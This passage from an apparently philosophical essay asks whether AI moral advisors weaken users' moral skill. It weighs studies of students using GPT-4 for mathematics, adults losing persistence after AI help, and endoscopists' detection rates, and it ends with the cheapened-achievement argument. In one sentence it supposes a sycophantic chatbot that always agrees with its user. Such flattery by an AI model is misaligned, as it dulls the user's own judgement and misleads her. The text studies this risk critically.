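As Landes and colleagues explain, Vallor thinks that acting well takes close attention to the details of each situation, and that people learn this only through repetition "under the right conditions". They compare the danger of relying on moral advice to that of relying on GPS, since people who always follow its directions get worse at finding their own way.

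Those conditions probably include finding out when one has made a mistake. A man who has spent thirty years settling family quarrels by siding with the loudest person has had plenty of practice, but may only have become quicker at doing the wrong thing. People also get better feedback on some moral skills than on others. If Nadia says something tactless about the care home, she will see it in her father's face, but she will get no equally clear sign of whether she gave her promise the right weight. Practice may therefore help people more with noticing what matters than with weighing it.

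The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "less skilled" can mean less skilled than before or less skilled than the person would otherwise have become. Nadia could lose a skill she already has, while her daughter, if she took every quarrel at school to a chatbot, might never acquire it. Lara and Deckers set a higher standard when they criticise principle-applying advisors, similar to the test Landes and colleagues use. They ask whether a person who lost the machine would judge better than she did before she started using it, and they doubt that she would. An advisor that leaves its users exactly as skilled as they were would fail this unaided-user test without deskilling anybody.

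Lara and Deckers also suggest that people who outsource moral decisions may become less confident in making them. If Nadia lost her confidence but kept her skill, she could still judge well when she had to. However, she would probably ask for advice more often and so practise less.

### Which skills an advisor leaves unused

How much practice an advisor removes depends on the skill and on the type of advisor. People who consult a chatbot have to describe their situation, so they still have to notice most of what matters. They would get less practice at noticing with a system that read their calendar and emails and worked out the problem itself. With an advisor that gives verdicts, they get no practice at weighing considerations. They get some when they set up an advisor that applies principles, and an advisor that asks questions may give them more than they would have had alone.

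None of the three advisors can act for her under pressure. When her father grabs her sleeve at the care home and begs her to take him back, she has a few seconds to respond and no time to type. Using an advisor does not take away her practice at responding in such moments, but it may affect how well prepared she is. If she moved him because a machine told her to, she may not know what to say to him. Landes and colleagues argue that people need interpretation and attention to develop moral virtues at all, so a decline in those abilities could also affect how she behaves in these moments.

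Whether a chatbot's advice reduces practice in moral reasoning also depends on what the advice replaces. People have always taken moral problems to friends, relatives and priests. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of thinking a problem through herself gets less practice. But someone who would otherwise have done whatever her brother said may get more, even from a chatbot that gives verdicts, because she at least has to describe the problem and decide whether to accept the answer.

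### The missing evidence

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether using a moral advisor weakens moral skill. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), most of the literature on moral deskilling consists of conceptual and narrative reviews. The review cites a quasi-experimental classroom study that found a modest link between AI and students' development. This link is consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection, but the study is not a direct test of moral skill.

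Such a test seems possible, at least for the skill of noticing morally relevant details. Researchers could give some people an advisor for several months and others none, then ask both groups to pick out those details in unfamiliar, cluttered stories like the ones Kilov and colleagues wrote. People who disagree about whether Nadia should move her father could still agree that her grandmother's death on a lonely ward is relevant. Until someone runs such an experiment, the nearest evidence comes from mathematics and medicine.

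### Answers and hints in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on a set of problems and then took a closed-book exam on similar ones. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had an assistant built on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT and would give them answers. The rest had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints but not the answer.

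The table shows the average marks out of 100, after adjustment for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Answer-giving assistant | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The answer-giving assistant raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The tutor raised practice marks by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam marks.

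The assistant was also often wrong. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that it was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message. But its mistakes do not seem to be the main reason for the poor exam marks, because pupils did not do clearly worse on the kinds of problem where it had made more logical errors. The researchers conclude that pupils used it as a "crutch" and did not engage with the material.

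This is only partly encouraging for questioning advisors. The tutor prevented the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook. The two systems also differed in more than whether they gave answers or hints, since only the tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. No designer could give a moral advisor an agreed solution to Nadia's problem, so its questions could not guide her towards the answer as a good mathematical hint does.

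Pupils misjudged how the assistant and the tutor affected them. Those with the assistant did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it. The pupils did get an exam mark, but Nadia would get no mark for her moral judgement, so it could get worse without her finding out.

### What happens when adults ask for answers

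Adults can do worse on their own after using AI for only ten or fifteen minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an assistant based on GPT-5 while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In their first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems. This removed weak solvers from the control group, but not weak solvers in the AI group who had got their answers from the assistant.

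A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, used a test beforehand to avoid this problem. A smaller gap remained, at 71% against 77%. In the first experiment, people also gave up more often once the AI was gone, skipping 20% of the problems compared with 11% in the control group. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The rest said they had not used it, and they solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well in the test beforehand. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have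 cared less about the task. Participants were also paid a flat fee to solve fraction problems, so they lost no money by skipping one. Nadia might be more persistent than they were because she cares a great deal about her father.

If the pattern carries over, the type of advisor matters less than what its user asks for, and Nadia will be tempted to ask for an answer when she is tired.

In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi report a randomised study of 122 pupils aged 14 to 18 that compared a Socratic chatbot, which guided pupils one step at a time, with a non-Socratic one. Pupils interacted much more with the Socratic chatbot but did not learn significantly more from it, and more of them found it unhelpful. Pupils in general struggled to apply what they had learned to new situations once the AI was gone. The study was small enough that it could have missed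 a modest benefit. Still, this study and the trials in which Socratic dialogue barely changed people's views on issues they had not discussed give little support to the hope that a few good conversations will build a general skill.

### Doctors who had the skill already

Failing to develop a skill is different from losing one. For evidence that people can lose an established skill, researchers on deskilling often cite studies of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they then used it on some days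 but not others.

In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of examinations done without AI (145 of 648). The data are compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The comparison was not randomised, and the later patients were slightly younger. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the season, a change in the mix of patients or a general trend could still explain it.

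A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
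| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but they did not clearly keep the improvement, so there is no good evidence that AI passed the unaided-user test either.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies had different results because the Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians relied on AI very little, since it did not improve their detection even while it was on. The less experienced ones were still learning during the study, and their ordinary progress could have hidden a loss.

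Spotting a growth on a screen is somewhat like spotting the one sentence in a long story that explains a promise, so if relying on AI can weaken the first kind of attention, it could plausibly weaken the second. A person who consults a chatbot every day would resemble the Polish doctors more than the Norwegian ones, and might do badly when she has to manage without it.

But endoscopists repeat the same task, while Nadia will probably decide only once whether to move her father, so she loses very little practice by asking for advice about it. She would lose much more if she also asked the chatbot how to answer her brother's angry messages, whether to tell her father where they are driving, and what she owes the neighbour who found him in the street. These small questions come up daily, and they are also the ones where other people's reactions give her some feedback. The risk of deskilling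 may therefore be greatest when she seeks advice on everyday questions, even though that advice seems least important.

### When losing some skill is worth it

Even if advice does weaken moral skill, that may be a price worth paying. Suppose Nadia judges well in 70% of the situations that call for moral judgement. With an advisor she would judge well in 90%, but after a year of relying on it she would manage only 60% on her own. If *a* is the share of situations in which she can consult it, she does better overall with the advisor when

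0.9*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*) > 0.7,

which means when *a* is more than one third. If she can consult it half the time, she judges well in 75% of situations. If she can consult it only one time in five, the figure falls to 66%, and she would have done better without it. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but they bring out what the unaided-user test ignores. It looks only at the 60%, although other people also benefit from the 90%. They also show why the test still matters. A great many moral situations, such as a cruel joke at dinner or a father pulling at a sleeve, are over before anyone could ask for advice.

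Landes and colleagues reply that moral skill has value in itself, as part of being human, unlike map-reading, which is valuable only for getting somewhere. They think that becoming a better cook or driver therefore could not make up for losing moral skill. Vallor writes that "we would be diminished as creatures" if we could not act justly and compassionately without our devices. This is plausible, but it mostly rules out trading moral skill for other skills. Nadia would be trading some of hers for her father's safety, which can matter more even if moral skill has value in itself.

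In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggest that no one should die or suffer mistreatment while someone takes the time to improve herself by her own efforts.

Some people also have less moral skill to lose, because they judge badly on their own. Gordon and colleagues describe a person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who is prone to violent outbursts and finds that medication gives him time to consider the consequences of his actions. An advisor could similarly give an angry man time to think by persuading him to wait ten minutes before sending a message. He would depend on the advisor, but he would also get to practise thinking before he acts, which his temper had mostly prevented.

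The trade is less attractive when the advisor is unreliable. The Turkish pupils' assistant was wrong about half the time, and they needed the skill they were failing to learn to spot its errors. Nadia would be in the same position if she relied on a sycophantic chatbot for years and her own judgement weakened, because she would be less likely to notice that it always agreed with her.

### Whether help cheapens moral improvement

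Suppose that an advisor does make Nadia a better person, and that she stays better without it. Some critics of human enhancement would still say that her improvement is worth less than if she had managed it alone. Gordon and colleagues call this the cheapened-achievement argument, which critics have more often aimed at drugs in sport and pills for studying. Applied to morality, it has two premises:

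1. When people improve morally with the help of an enhancer, they do so less through their own effort and ability.
2. The value of a moral achievement, or the praise it deserves, depends on substantial effort and ability of one's own.

One argument holds that using an enhancer makes an achievement less valuable or praiseworthy because it takes less effort. The link between effort and value has some appeal, since we admire someone who climbs a mountain more than someone who takes a helicopter to the top. The philosopher Michael Sandel says that when someone uses enhancing drugs, any credit belongs "to the pharmacist". Others think an achievement is worth less if there was no real risk of failing.

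Gordon and colleagues test the argument on two hypothetical women, Alison and Beth, who both lose their tempers, hold grudges and cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years working on her character. Beth takes a pill that instantly gives her exactly the same beliefs, motives and habits, which last just as long. Many people would feel that only Alison has achieved something.

Gordon and colleagues accept that the argument may succeed against a pill like Beth's, which would determine the result by itself. They deny that it succeeds against aids that only make a person's own efforts more effective. Someone might read Tolstoy after taking a drug that made the moral lessons more vivid, but she would still have to read the book and think about it. They put Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant in this group, because nobody can improve by using it without doing the thinking. This assumes the assistant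 works roughly as its designers intend, which Gordon and colleagues say is an open empirical question. The experiments with pupils are a reason for caution, since a person can have a long and lively conversation with a Socratic chatbot and learn little from it.

The argument hardly applies to an advisor that only gives verdicts, because a verdict without reasons may leave Nadia's character unchanged, and then there is no improvement to devalue. She may still deserve credit for asking when she could have avoided the question, and for going through with a move she dreaded.

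Gordon and colleagues also point out that if an enhancer makes an achievement less valuable, that is a reason against using it only if other things are equal. For Nadia they rarely would be. If an advisor helped her to be more patient with her father, she might deserve a little less praise than a daughter who had learned patience alone, but that would not make her father any worse off.
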